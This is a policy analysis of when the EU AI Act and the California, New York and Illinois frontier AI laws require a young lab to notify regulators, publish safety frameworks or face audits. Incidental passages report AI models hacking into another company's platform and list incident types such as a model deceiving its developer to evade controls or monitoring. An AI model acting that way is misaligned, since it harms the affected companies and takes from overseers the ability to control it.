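The EU usually defines a small or medium-sized company as one with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A lab with forty employees, no revenue and a billion dollars in the bank can therefore qualify, unless a large shareholder's figures count towards its own.

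### Who has signed

In August 2025 the European Commission announced 26 early signatories of the code (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. xAI is the only signatory known to have passed 10^26 FLOP as a young lab. Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Recursive Superintelligence, Discovery Loop and Mirendil were not listed, though the Commission notes that new names can take a while to appear. The Act lets companies without a systemic-risk model sign the safety chapter, so a lab whose models are all below the EU threshold could still sign it.

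A company that has not signed the Code must still give notice, meet the four duties in Article 55, and show the AI Office by other means that it meets them. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It may also reduce a fine for a company that has kept to the Code.

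Labs that have not signed the Code are not bound by its timetable. The law sets them a deadline for notification but not for a safety framework. Such a lab would have to assess risks from the time its model passes 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Office would have to judge without a fixed deadline whether the lab was taking too long.

### Before a model reaches the market

The Act's definitions, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 52* prints alongside the two-week rule, appear to remove much of the rule's effect. A *provider* develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market. The definition of a *general-purpose AI model* excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Since the duty to notify falls on the provider of a general-purpose model, a lab in the middle of its first training run could argue that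 it is not yet a provider and does not yet have a general-purpose model.

Other parts of the Act support that reply. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development work on models before release. According to Recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models should apply once the models are on the market.

The Commission nevertheless expects notice before training, and it also has good arguments. If the duty began only at release, the words "it will be met" would have almost no use, because the main training would already be over. Recital 112 describes early notice as a way for the AI Office to anticipate releases, which makes sense only if notice comes before release. Other recitals call for risk management and security throughout a model's life. Even recital 97 says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties.

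The guidelines apply this view to training runs that were only planned. A company that on 2 August 2025 was planning to train a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market" had two weeks to notify the Commission. For a lab that intends to sell in Europe, the Commission's reading seems better, since the alternative gives half a sentence of Article 52 almost no effect. The Commission's reading is weaker for a lab with no such intention. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

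The Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it trains or is based. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before release. If a Californian lab plans a European launch, the Commission expects the same notice from it as from a lab in Paris.

The rule partly covers **internal use**. The Commission treats a model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that sorts job applications from Europeans would qualify, but one that only helps the lab's researchers probably would not.

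Labs that want AI to improve AI, such as Recursive and Discovery Loop, could fall between those examples. Suppose a lab never releases its large model but uses it to write the training data for a small one, which it sells in Europe. The lab would call this research, and the Commission could answer that the large model is essential to the product. The guidelines don't discuss such a case. The small model may well stay below 10^25 FLOP, because its total doesn't include the compute used to train the large one. In that case, if the lab's view prevailed, the Commission would receive no notice of either model.

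A lab that hasn't decided whether to sell in Europe can argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission yet, because the phrase "with a view to" depends on the lab's intentions. A less honest lab could easily use the same argument to delay. The Commission could look for evidence of the real plan in investor presentations or talks with European customers, but only after it had started to investigate. Once a lab whose model is already above the threshold decides to sell in Europe, it has at most two weeks to notify the Commission.

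If a lab clearly excludes distribution and use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells that product there, the Commission regards the other company as the model's provider.

### Designation and unknown labs

The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert* from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors the Commission should consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, the model's autonomy and tools, and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a large reach once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, which must wait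 six months before requesting a reassessment.

This procedure could cover a young lab that builds a very capable model with little compute, but mostly after release, when outsiders can test the model and count its users. Before release, the lab could again cite the research exemption.

Article 52 also lets the Commission designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice, though the Commission must first find out that the model exists. The duties then apply retroactively, from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider.

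The Act doesn't require investors or data-centre owners to report a new lab, so the AI Office depends on the lab itself, the scientific panel, the press, and people who come forward to learn of one. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes three reporting channels that opened in August 2026. Anyone can file a complaint, companies that build on a model can report its provider, and people who work with a provider can pass on information confidentially. An employee of a secretive lab is the most likely of these sources to know about a training run before it ends.

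In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The EU learned of it from a company blog post, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained about this. The Commission could easily miss an unpublicized training run at an obscure company if it can miss an incident at one of the best-known AI companies.

A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development. They recommended a special unit to do this and a safety staff of 100. The Office has since grown. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that it is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, including new firms, while Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*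 that its evaluation unit has 36 people.

One employee could find many of the new labs by reading funding announcements and writing to each company. The guidelines encourage informal contact during training, and sending such a letter would require no special power. The letter would also make it harder for a lab to say later that it hadn't known about the rule.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing a request for information, and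 reports that it can evaluate models before release. If a lab has never sold anything in Europe, the Commission would first have to establish that the lab is a provider.

The maximum fine for a company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million, roughly a tenth of what the example lab pays for the compute in its first run. A well-funded lab could treat such a fine as a business expense, so the threat of losing the European market matters more, at least to a lab that wants to enter it.

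The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and infers from the requests that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

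Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Publicly known enforcement has therefore consisted of questions and warnings to companies the Commission already knew. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, with allowances for trade secrets, so outsiders should eventually see which labs' models it has classified as such.

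The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, did not change the two-week rule in Article 52. The European Commission marks the omnibus's changes in its online text of the Act, and there are none in that article. The package did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

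### The example lab's deadlines

The example lab plans to release its model in the EU, so on the Commission's reading it has to give notice before training. It fixes the size of its run on 1 August 2027, which would put the two-week deadline on Sunday 15 August. The EU's general rules on time limits move the deadline to the next working day, Monday 16 August. The run begins on 1 September, so the Commission would have at least 16 days' warning.

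The deadline could be earlier. On 1 June the lab signs a contract for 20,000 chips, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in six days. The Commission could argue that it was reasonably foreseeable at signing that the lab would cross the threshold, which would make the notice due on 15 June. The lab could respond that it might have used the chips for many smaller runs instead.

If the lab claims it knew only when its total passed 10^25 FLOP, on about 6 September, its two weeks end on 20 September. By then training has used about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a fifth of the planned total. This claim is very weak, because five weeks earlier the lab had chosen a run of fifteen times the threshold, and no plausible error in its estimate could have brought the total below the threshold.

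| The lab's position | Notice due | Compute used by then (FLOP) | Framework due, if it signed the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knew on 1 August 2027 | 16 August 2027 | 0 | 13 September 2027 |
| It knew only on crossing 10^25 | 20 September 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 18 October 2027 |
| It decided on 1 February 2028 to sell in the EU | 15 February 2028 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 16 February 2028 |
| It uses the model only for its own research | Probably never | 1.5 × 10^26 | Probably never |

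The framework dates are based on the lab giving notice on the last permitted day. In that case, even if the lab admits it knew on 1 August, its framework is due 12 days after training starts. The framework is due before training only if the lab gives notice promptly. If it notifies the Commission on 1 August, the four weeks end on 29 August, three days before the run. A lab that has not signed the Code has no deadline for a framework.

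The model report is due on 1 March 2028, the day of release, or by 22 March if the AI Office accepts a delay. The lab's staff will have been using the model since 1 December.

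## The California, New York and Illinois laws

Three US states have laws on frontier AI, and none of them would require the example lab to tell anyone about its first training run before it starts. Each law has two tiers. A company enters the lower tier, as a frontier developer, on the day it begins a frontier training run, and it has very few obligations until it releases the model. The upper tier is for large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, and only they have to publish a safety framework. The example lab enters the lower tier on 1 September 2027 and the upper tier on 1 January 2030.

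California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and use most of California's definitions word for word. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the result a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in these states anyway.

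California's legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. It says this in the findings that open SB 53, which are reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

### Conflicting summaries

Readers who rely on summaries of these laws are likely to get some of them wrong. New York enacted one version of the RAISE Act in 2025 and replaced it in 2026. The first version had a test based on $100 million of compute costs, and descriptions of it still circulate, apparently including Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The replacement bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article in full and contains no compute-cost test. Public.Law's copy of one section,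 *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), listed 3 April 2026 as its last update when checked in October 2026.

Summaries also differ on how quickly a developer must report an incident. The statutes allow 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Law firms give different dates for the signing of Illinois's SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says 7 July.

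These are the duties in the statutes themselves:

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | At release | At release | At release |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
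| Protection of whistleblowers | Every frontier developer | Yes | Not in the Act | Yes |
| Published safety framework | Large only | Since 2026 | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large only | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Disclosure statement (registration) | Large only | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | Large only | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

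### What every frontier developer owes

The **transparency report** is less demanding than it sounds. Before or when it releases a frontier model, the developer has to publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A lab could write this in an afternoon. It doesn't have to run safety tests or report any it has run.

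Release means making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Publishing the weights counts as release, but giving the model to outside testers does not. A company that never releases its model, as Recursive Superintelligence or Discovery Loop might choose to do, would never have to publish a transparency report.

**Incident reports** can come earlier, because they also cover internal use. The laws list four kinds of critical safety incident:

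- someone steals, alters or gets into the model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

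A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

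SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident in 2026, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A developer would not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers if it injured nobody, caused only a few million dollars of damage and never deceived the developer. The example lab would also not have to report the theft of its weights in December 2027 until someone used them to hurt people.

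The laws also don't make clear whether the duty applies throughout the run, but it probably does. They define a frontier developer to include anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which makes sense only if the model counts as one from the start. However, they define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP. The example lab's run will have used about 7.6 × 10^25 by 15 October 2027, so the lab could argue that it doesn't have a frontier model yet.

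Illinois law is less clear about when a lab becomes a frontier developer. California and New York count the compute that a developer "intends to use", but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) omits those words. A lab could claim that in Illinois it becomes a frontier developer only when its total passes 10^26 FLOP, which for the example lab is about 28 October. However, the Illinois definition also covers a company that "initiates" training, which weakens that claim because no company has used 10^26 FLOP on the day it starts.

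The rule on misleading statements covers what a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk, so a lab that says nothing about catastrophic risk complies. The rule excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

California and Illinois also forbid any frontier developer to silence or punish a *covered employee* who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab of forty people may not have given anyone that job, in which case the employees best placed to notice a problem would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

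### What only a large frontier developer owes

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards follow, and how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risk from internal use of its models. New York requires somewhat more than California. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) calls for a description "in detail" of how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it.

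The company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. But the company must comply with the framework, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't.

Large developers have to add safety information to their transparency reports, including summaries of their risk assessments and how much outsiders took part. They also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, and are the only routine reports under the three laws from which a state could learn of a dangerous model before its release. The example lab won't have to assess its staff's use of the model before release.

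### Registration in New York and Illinois

One New York rule appears to apply before training. Under section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, printed in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must also pay its share of the costs of the regulator, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services.

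For an established company, New York's law comes close to requiring registration before training. For example, a retailer with billions in revenue that trains its first frontier model in the state becomes a large frontier developer as soon as the run starts. Development without a statement is illegal from then on, so the retailer has to file first. But the required statement covers only the company's names and addresses, its owners and three contact people. The company doesn't have to give the size of the run, its start date or any safety plans, though the office may ask for more.

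The example lab has no revenue, so the prohibition doesn't apply to it. Subdivision 5 of the same section could be read to close this gap. It lets the office fine "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" partly in New York without a current disclosure on file "as required by this section". Read literally, "any person" includes a company with no revenue. Lawmakers wrote "large frontier developer" in the neighbouring subdivisions, and courts often presume that a change of wording is deliberate.

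The narrower reading is still much more likely. A person can't fail to file a disclosure "as required by this section" if the section doesn't require one, and subdivision 1 requires it only of large frontier developers. The statement has to identify "the large frontier developer", so a small lab couldn't truthfully complete it. New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model", the phrase in subdivision 5, which looks like an accidental blend of the two. Illinois's law contains the same phrase, probably because its drafters copied New York's.

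Even if a court took "any person" literally, the fine would be $1,000 a day. From 1 September 2027 to the end of 2029 that would total $853,000, about 0.6 per cent of what the example lab pays for the compute in its first run.

The New York law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If the example lab keeps its staff and chips elsewhere, the law would first apply to it when it releases its model on 1 March 2028. Reflection AI, which is based in New York, would come under the law as soon as it began a frontier run there.

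From 1 January 2027, Illinois will have nearly the same registration rule as New York, but with renewal every year instead of every two. Both states will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, while California has no register. So none of the three will have a list of frontier developers below the revenue threshold, where a young lab would be.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For the example lab, that is 1 April 2030.

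The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company can't make the fee depend on the result. It must give the auditor access to the unredacted versions of what it publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, it must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The law doesn't set a deadline for finishing the first audit.

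The audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. An auditor would check whether the company did what it promised in its framework, and whether its internal controls and senior staff are adequate. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it carefully.

### The delay in "preceding calendar year"

The $500 million test applies to revenue in the preceding calendar year. If the example lab earns its $800 million in 2029 at a steady rate, it passes $500 million in mid-August, but its legal status doesn't change until 1 January 2030, when 2029 becomes the preceding year. That is 28 months after the training run began and 22 months after the release.

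A fast-growing company can get a longer delay. For example, a lab that starts selling on 1 July 2028 and earns $80 million a month takes in $480 million in 2028. It therefore stays in the lower tier throughout 2029, although it earns $960 million that year. By the time it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2030, it has earned $1.44 billion.

The upper tier depends on revenue, which doesn't include money from investors, so a lab that raises $10 billion and sells nothing stays out of it. Reflection, for example, will have to publish a transparency report at release if its planned larger model passes 10^26 FLOP. But if FutureSearch's forecasts are right, its 2027 revenue will be too low for it to have to publish a framework in 2028.

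The laws give a company no time to adjust, except that Illinois allows 90 days before the audit. The framework and both disclosure statements are due on January 1, before the company has closed its accounts for the previous year. A lab that expects to finish the year near the threshold would be wise to prepare in the autumn.

### Whose revenue counts

A developer's revenue includes that of its *affiliates*, meaning anyone who controls it, anyone it controls, and anyone under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. All three states use this definition, but none defines "control". Elsewhere in US law, such as in federal securities rules, control usually means the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or other means, and a court would probably start from that definition.

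If a company with $600 million in revenue sets up a wholly owned lab, the lab is a large frontier developer from the first day of its first frontier run. The revenue of sister companies under the same parent also counts.

A **founder-controlled group** works the same way if one person controls both companies. New York and Illinois expressly include individuals in their definition of a person. If a founder holds most of the votes in both a new lab and an old software company, the two are under common control, even if neither owns shares in the other. The example lab's founder has no other business, so this adds no other company to the lab's group.

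A minority investor's revenue usually doesn't count toward a lab's total. If a chip maker with vast revenue owns a tenth of a lab and the founders run it, the chip maker's revenue is left out. The answer is less clear when an investor with 30 per cent of the shares can also appoint half the board, veto the budget, or cut off the lab's only supply of chips. Each of these powers gives the investor influence, but the statutes don't specify when influence becomes control. A lab that wants to stay in the lower tier therefore has a reason to keep its rich backers just short of control, at least on paper.

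The laws don't specify what happens if a lab's ownership changes during a year. The most natural reading is that the relevant revenue is what the lab's current affiliates earned in the previous year. Under that reading, if a large company bought the example lab in 2028, the lab would need a framework on the day the sale closed.

New York's and Illinois's disclosure statements would help with these questions, because a privately held developer has to list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. But only companies that already accept that they count as large will file one.

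### Testing xAI on California's rule

xAI is the one young lab known to have crossed the threshold. Had SB 53 existed at the time, xAI's tier would have depended on revenue in the calendar year before the Grok 3 run began. That year was 2023, since the run can't have started much before September 2024, when its cluster came online. xAI released its first chatbot only in November 2023, to paying subscribers of the social network X, so its own revenue that year was surely far below $500 million.

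Including X's revenue changes the result. Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, in October 2022 and took it private, so there are no public accounts for 2023. Its last annual report, for 2021, showed revenue of $5.08 billion. Many advertisers left after the purchase, but revenue would have had to fall by 90 per cent from its 2021 level to reach the threshold, and press estimates for 2023 were still in the billions.

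Musk almost certainly controlled X. He also founded and led xAI, and press estimates put his stake at more than half, though xAI's share register wasn't public. If those estimates are right, the two companies were affiliates, and xAI would have been a large frontier developer from the first day of the run. It would have had to publish a framework before Grok 3 existed and provide safety summaries when it released the model.

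So the rule works for xAI, but only because its founder also owned a social network. A lab with the same chips and the same model, but whose founder had no other companies, would have started the training run in the lower tier. It would still have been there at release unless it had earned more than $500 million in 2024, and xAI's own revenue that year was reportedly far below that. Most young labs are more like this second lab than like xAI.

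### The example lab's duties, by date

| Date | What happens | What the lab owes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | It fixes the size of its run | Nothing |
| 1 September 2027 | The run begins and the lab becomes a frontier developer | Incident reports, no misleading statements, protection of covered employees |
| About 28 October 2027 | The total passes 10^26 FLOP | The same, now even on the strictest reading of Illinois's definition |
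| 1 December 2027 | Staff begin to use the model | Nothing new |
| 1 March 2028 | The lab releases the model | A transparency report without safety results |
| 1 January 2029 | 2028 revenue was $200 million | Nothing new |
| 1 January 2030 | 2029 revenue was $800 million, so the lab is a large frontier developer | A published framework, and disclosure statements in New York and Illinois |
| About 1 April 2030 | Three months in the upper tier | Summaries of any internal-use risk assessments, and the start of Illinois's audit duty |

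The table assumes that the lab has enough presence in each state for that state's law to apply. The 2028 transparency report is the first document the lab must publish and, unless there is an incident, the first sign to any of the three states that the lab has trained a frontier model. If the lab released a second frontier model in 2029, it could again leave out the safety results.

### Penalties and enforcement

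The civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the example lab releases its model without a transparency report, or hides a critical safety incident, it breaks the law in all three states but faces no civil penalty under these provisions.

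Other laws may fill part of the gap. In California, a covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue any frontier developer, whatever its revenue. California's unfair-competition law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so the attorney general could try to use it against a small lab that breaches SB 53. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the lab could reply that the legislature chose to penalise only large companies.

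No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known after eleven months, and the other two laws aren't yet in force. *California Just Built an AI Enforcement Unit* (Ho, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a programme for AI oversight and enforcement in February 2026. His office was investigating xAI at the time over sexual images that Grok made of people without their consent, a matter unrelated to SB 53's rules on catastrophic risk.

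None of the newer labs is publicly known to have published a framework or transparency report under SB 53. Reflection didn't need to, because its models are below the threshold, and the same is almost certainly true of Mirendil. The others haven't disclosed the size of their training runs. A lab may also put the required facts into an ordinary model card, the document that usually accompanies a release, and it doesn't have to state that it is a frontier developer. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the lab broke the law or was never covered by it.

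### Changes under discussion

California's regulators can't change the revenue threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers, but the legislature removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's list of required reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date.

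The department's instructions fit the problem of young labs quite well. It must consider whether a developer can find out before training if the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The upper tier is meant to apply to "well-resourced" frontier developers, and a lab with a billion dollars surely qualifies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also lists which companies to cover among the choices that California still has to make well.

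New York's office has more freedom. It may write rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements, and the section granting this power doesn't limit either to large developers. The office could perhaps ask every frontier developer for a short report when a training run begins. It probably couldn't demand a framework from a small lab, because the Act assigns that duty based on revenue.

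A much larger change may come from California. On 18 November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing and verification during training and before release. The recommendations would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. If lawmakers adopted them as written, the revenue threshold would matter much less. Gavin Newsom leaves office in January, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation then, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

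Even if California acts quickly, a new law may come too late for the example lab. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, unless two-thirds of the legislature vote to make them urgent or the state uses another fast route. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 1 January 2028, five weeks after the lab's run ends and two months before the release.

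## Spending tests, official designation and the burden on start-ups

California's SB 53 had no revenue threshold until two months before it passed. The version of 8 July 2025 required any "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 FLOP, to publish a safety framework. Under that version, the example lab would have had to publish a framework from 1 September 2027, the day its training run begins.

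At a hearing on 16 July, the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add a second condition of annual revenue above $100 million. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that hearing, the change would spare smaller start-ups an undue burden, and Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal. The committee added the revenue test even though the governor's working group, whose report it cites, had warned against general measures of company size.

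By early September the threshold had risen to $500 million. In its second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns, which also included removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The increase was therefore a political concession and did not reflect a finding about which companies are dangerous.

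Some of the opponents didn't want the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with a powerful model. The argument is sound, though the trade groups' motives may have been mixed, because large companies would gain if their smaller rivals had the same duties.

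The choice between the two figures matters less than it seems. With a threshold of $100 million, the example lab's 2028 revenue would put it in the upper tier on 1 January 2029. That is a year earlier than under the law as passed, but still ten months after the release.

### The case for sparing start-ups

Writing a safety framework takes roughly as much work at a company with forty employees as at one with four thousand, so it costs the small company more relative to its size. The large developers have also done much of the work already, so SB 53 adds little to their costs. Anthropic told the committee that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already follow. A newcomer has to pay for all the compliance work at once, before it has any income.

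A rule like that can protect incumbents from competition, and less competition may be bad for safety. According to the committee's analyses, if hospitals and banks all depend on a few models, one flaw could disrupt many of them at once. Most newcomers will also trail the leaders, so their models may add little new danger. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado calls duties on such developers a "compliance tax".

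How large the tax would be is hard to establish. The newsletter post *More on SB 53* calls compliance programmes on this scale expensive but doesn't put a price on them. The following figures are assumptions, chosen only to show the likely order of magnitude for a lab like the example lab:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and reports | Two employees at $600,000 each | $1.2 million |
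| Evaluation programme | Eight employees at $600,000 each, and $3 million of computing | $7.8 million |
| Independent audit | A flat fee | $1 million |
| Total | | $10 million |

Ten million dollars is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but for the example lab it is 1 per cent of all the money it has raised and about 7 per cent of the computing cost of its first run. The start-up argument is therefore right that the burden is proportionally heavier for the lab, though the lab can afford it even if the cost is two or three times as high. Staffing may be the bigger problem, since ten people are a quarter of the lab's forty staff, but it could hire outside testers for some of the work.

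The argument is much stronger for a start-up with $5 million, but that start-up can't pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs around $100 million. This means the compute threshold excludes poor companies by itself for now, but it will stop doing so as computing gets cheaper. A second test of a developer's resources will then become more useful.

*More on SB 53* opposes the law for companies of every size, but it also gives good reasons why revenue is a poor second test. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is no safer because a lean start-up built it. A large company can avoid the duties by buying from a small, exempt one. A threshold can also discourage companies from growing, as France's rules for firms with fifty employees are thought to do. Revenue also has nothing to do with AI. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million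 in 2024.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base coverage on how much a company spends on AI research and development. Their first reason is that training compute is becoming harder to count and less informative. For example, when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, states could differ on whether to count the repeated stretch twice. They could also differ on whether the law should cover a strong successor trained with little compute, using a more efficient design that a covered model discovered.

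A test based on dangerous abilities also gives a company a reason not to look for them, if finding one would bring the company under the law.

Their other main reason is that some risks come from the company's conduct rather than from any single model. A thief may steal a powerful training method, an employee may sabotage the safety systems, or managers may quietly abolish an internal check. Dozens of small models working together may also be as dangerous as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with American financial regulation, where many duties depend on the type and size of the institution, because a bank's products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A covered AI company would regularly report its findings on all its models, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a "new" one.

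Regular reports would also cover companies such as Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop, which may never release their most important models.

Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The test for planned spending matters most for newcomers, because it can cover them before they have a full year of spending behind them. Reflection AI's rent for SpaceX's chips comes to $1.8 billion for 2027. If most of that is for research and training, the test would cover Reflection from 1 January 2027, regardless of its revenue.

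The example lab would not be covered, since a company that has raised $1 billion can't spend more than that in its first year. Ball and Ramakrishnan set the spending threshold high to spare start-ups and to save regulators' time for the five to ten American firms they consider at the frontier. They offer the figure only as an illustration and admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier.

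They also mention a hybrid rule that would cover a whole company if one of its models took more than 10^26 FLOP or cost $100 million to train. Compute would still be difficult to count, but the rule would apply to the example lab during its first training run.

### When spending reaches $100 million

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a federal blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, with a much lower spending test. It covers developers that have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year and have either trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP or begun a run intended to use that much. ARI says it wants to cover only a handful of well-resourced developers. The blueprint's standards would apply to models used inside the company as well as to released ones.

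The example lab meets the first condition on 1 September 2027. When it meets the second depends on the price of a chip-hour. The run takes about 42 million chip-hours, which cost $150 million at an assumed price of $3.60 each, in line with the earlier estimate from Grok 4. At that price, the lab's 20,000 chips cost about $1.73 million a day, and spending reaches $100 million after 58 days.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run | Spending reaches $100 million |
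|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $83 million | 14 December 2027, if the chips continue training after the run |
| $3.60 | $150 million | 28 October 2027 |
| $5.00 | $208 million | 12 October 2027 |

At $3.60, one dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, so the lab passes $100 million and 10^26 FLOP on the same day. At $2.00, the first run alone never reaches the spending threshold. Earlier experiments would bring each date forward, because ARI counts all of a developer's training together. Another $20 million of small training runs would move the 28 October date to 17 October.

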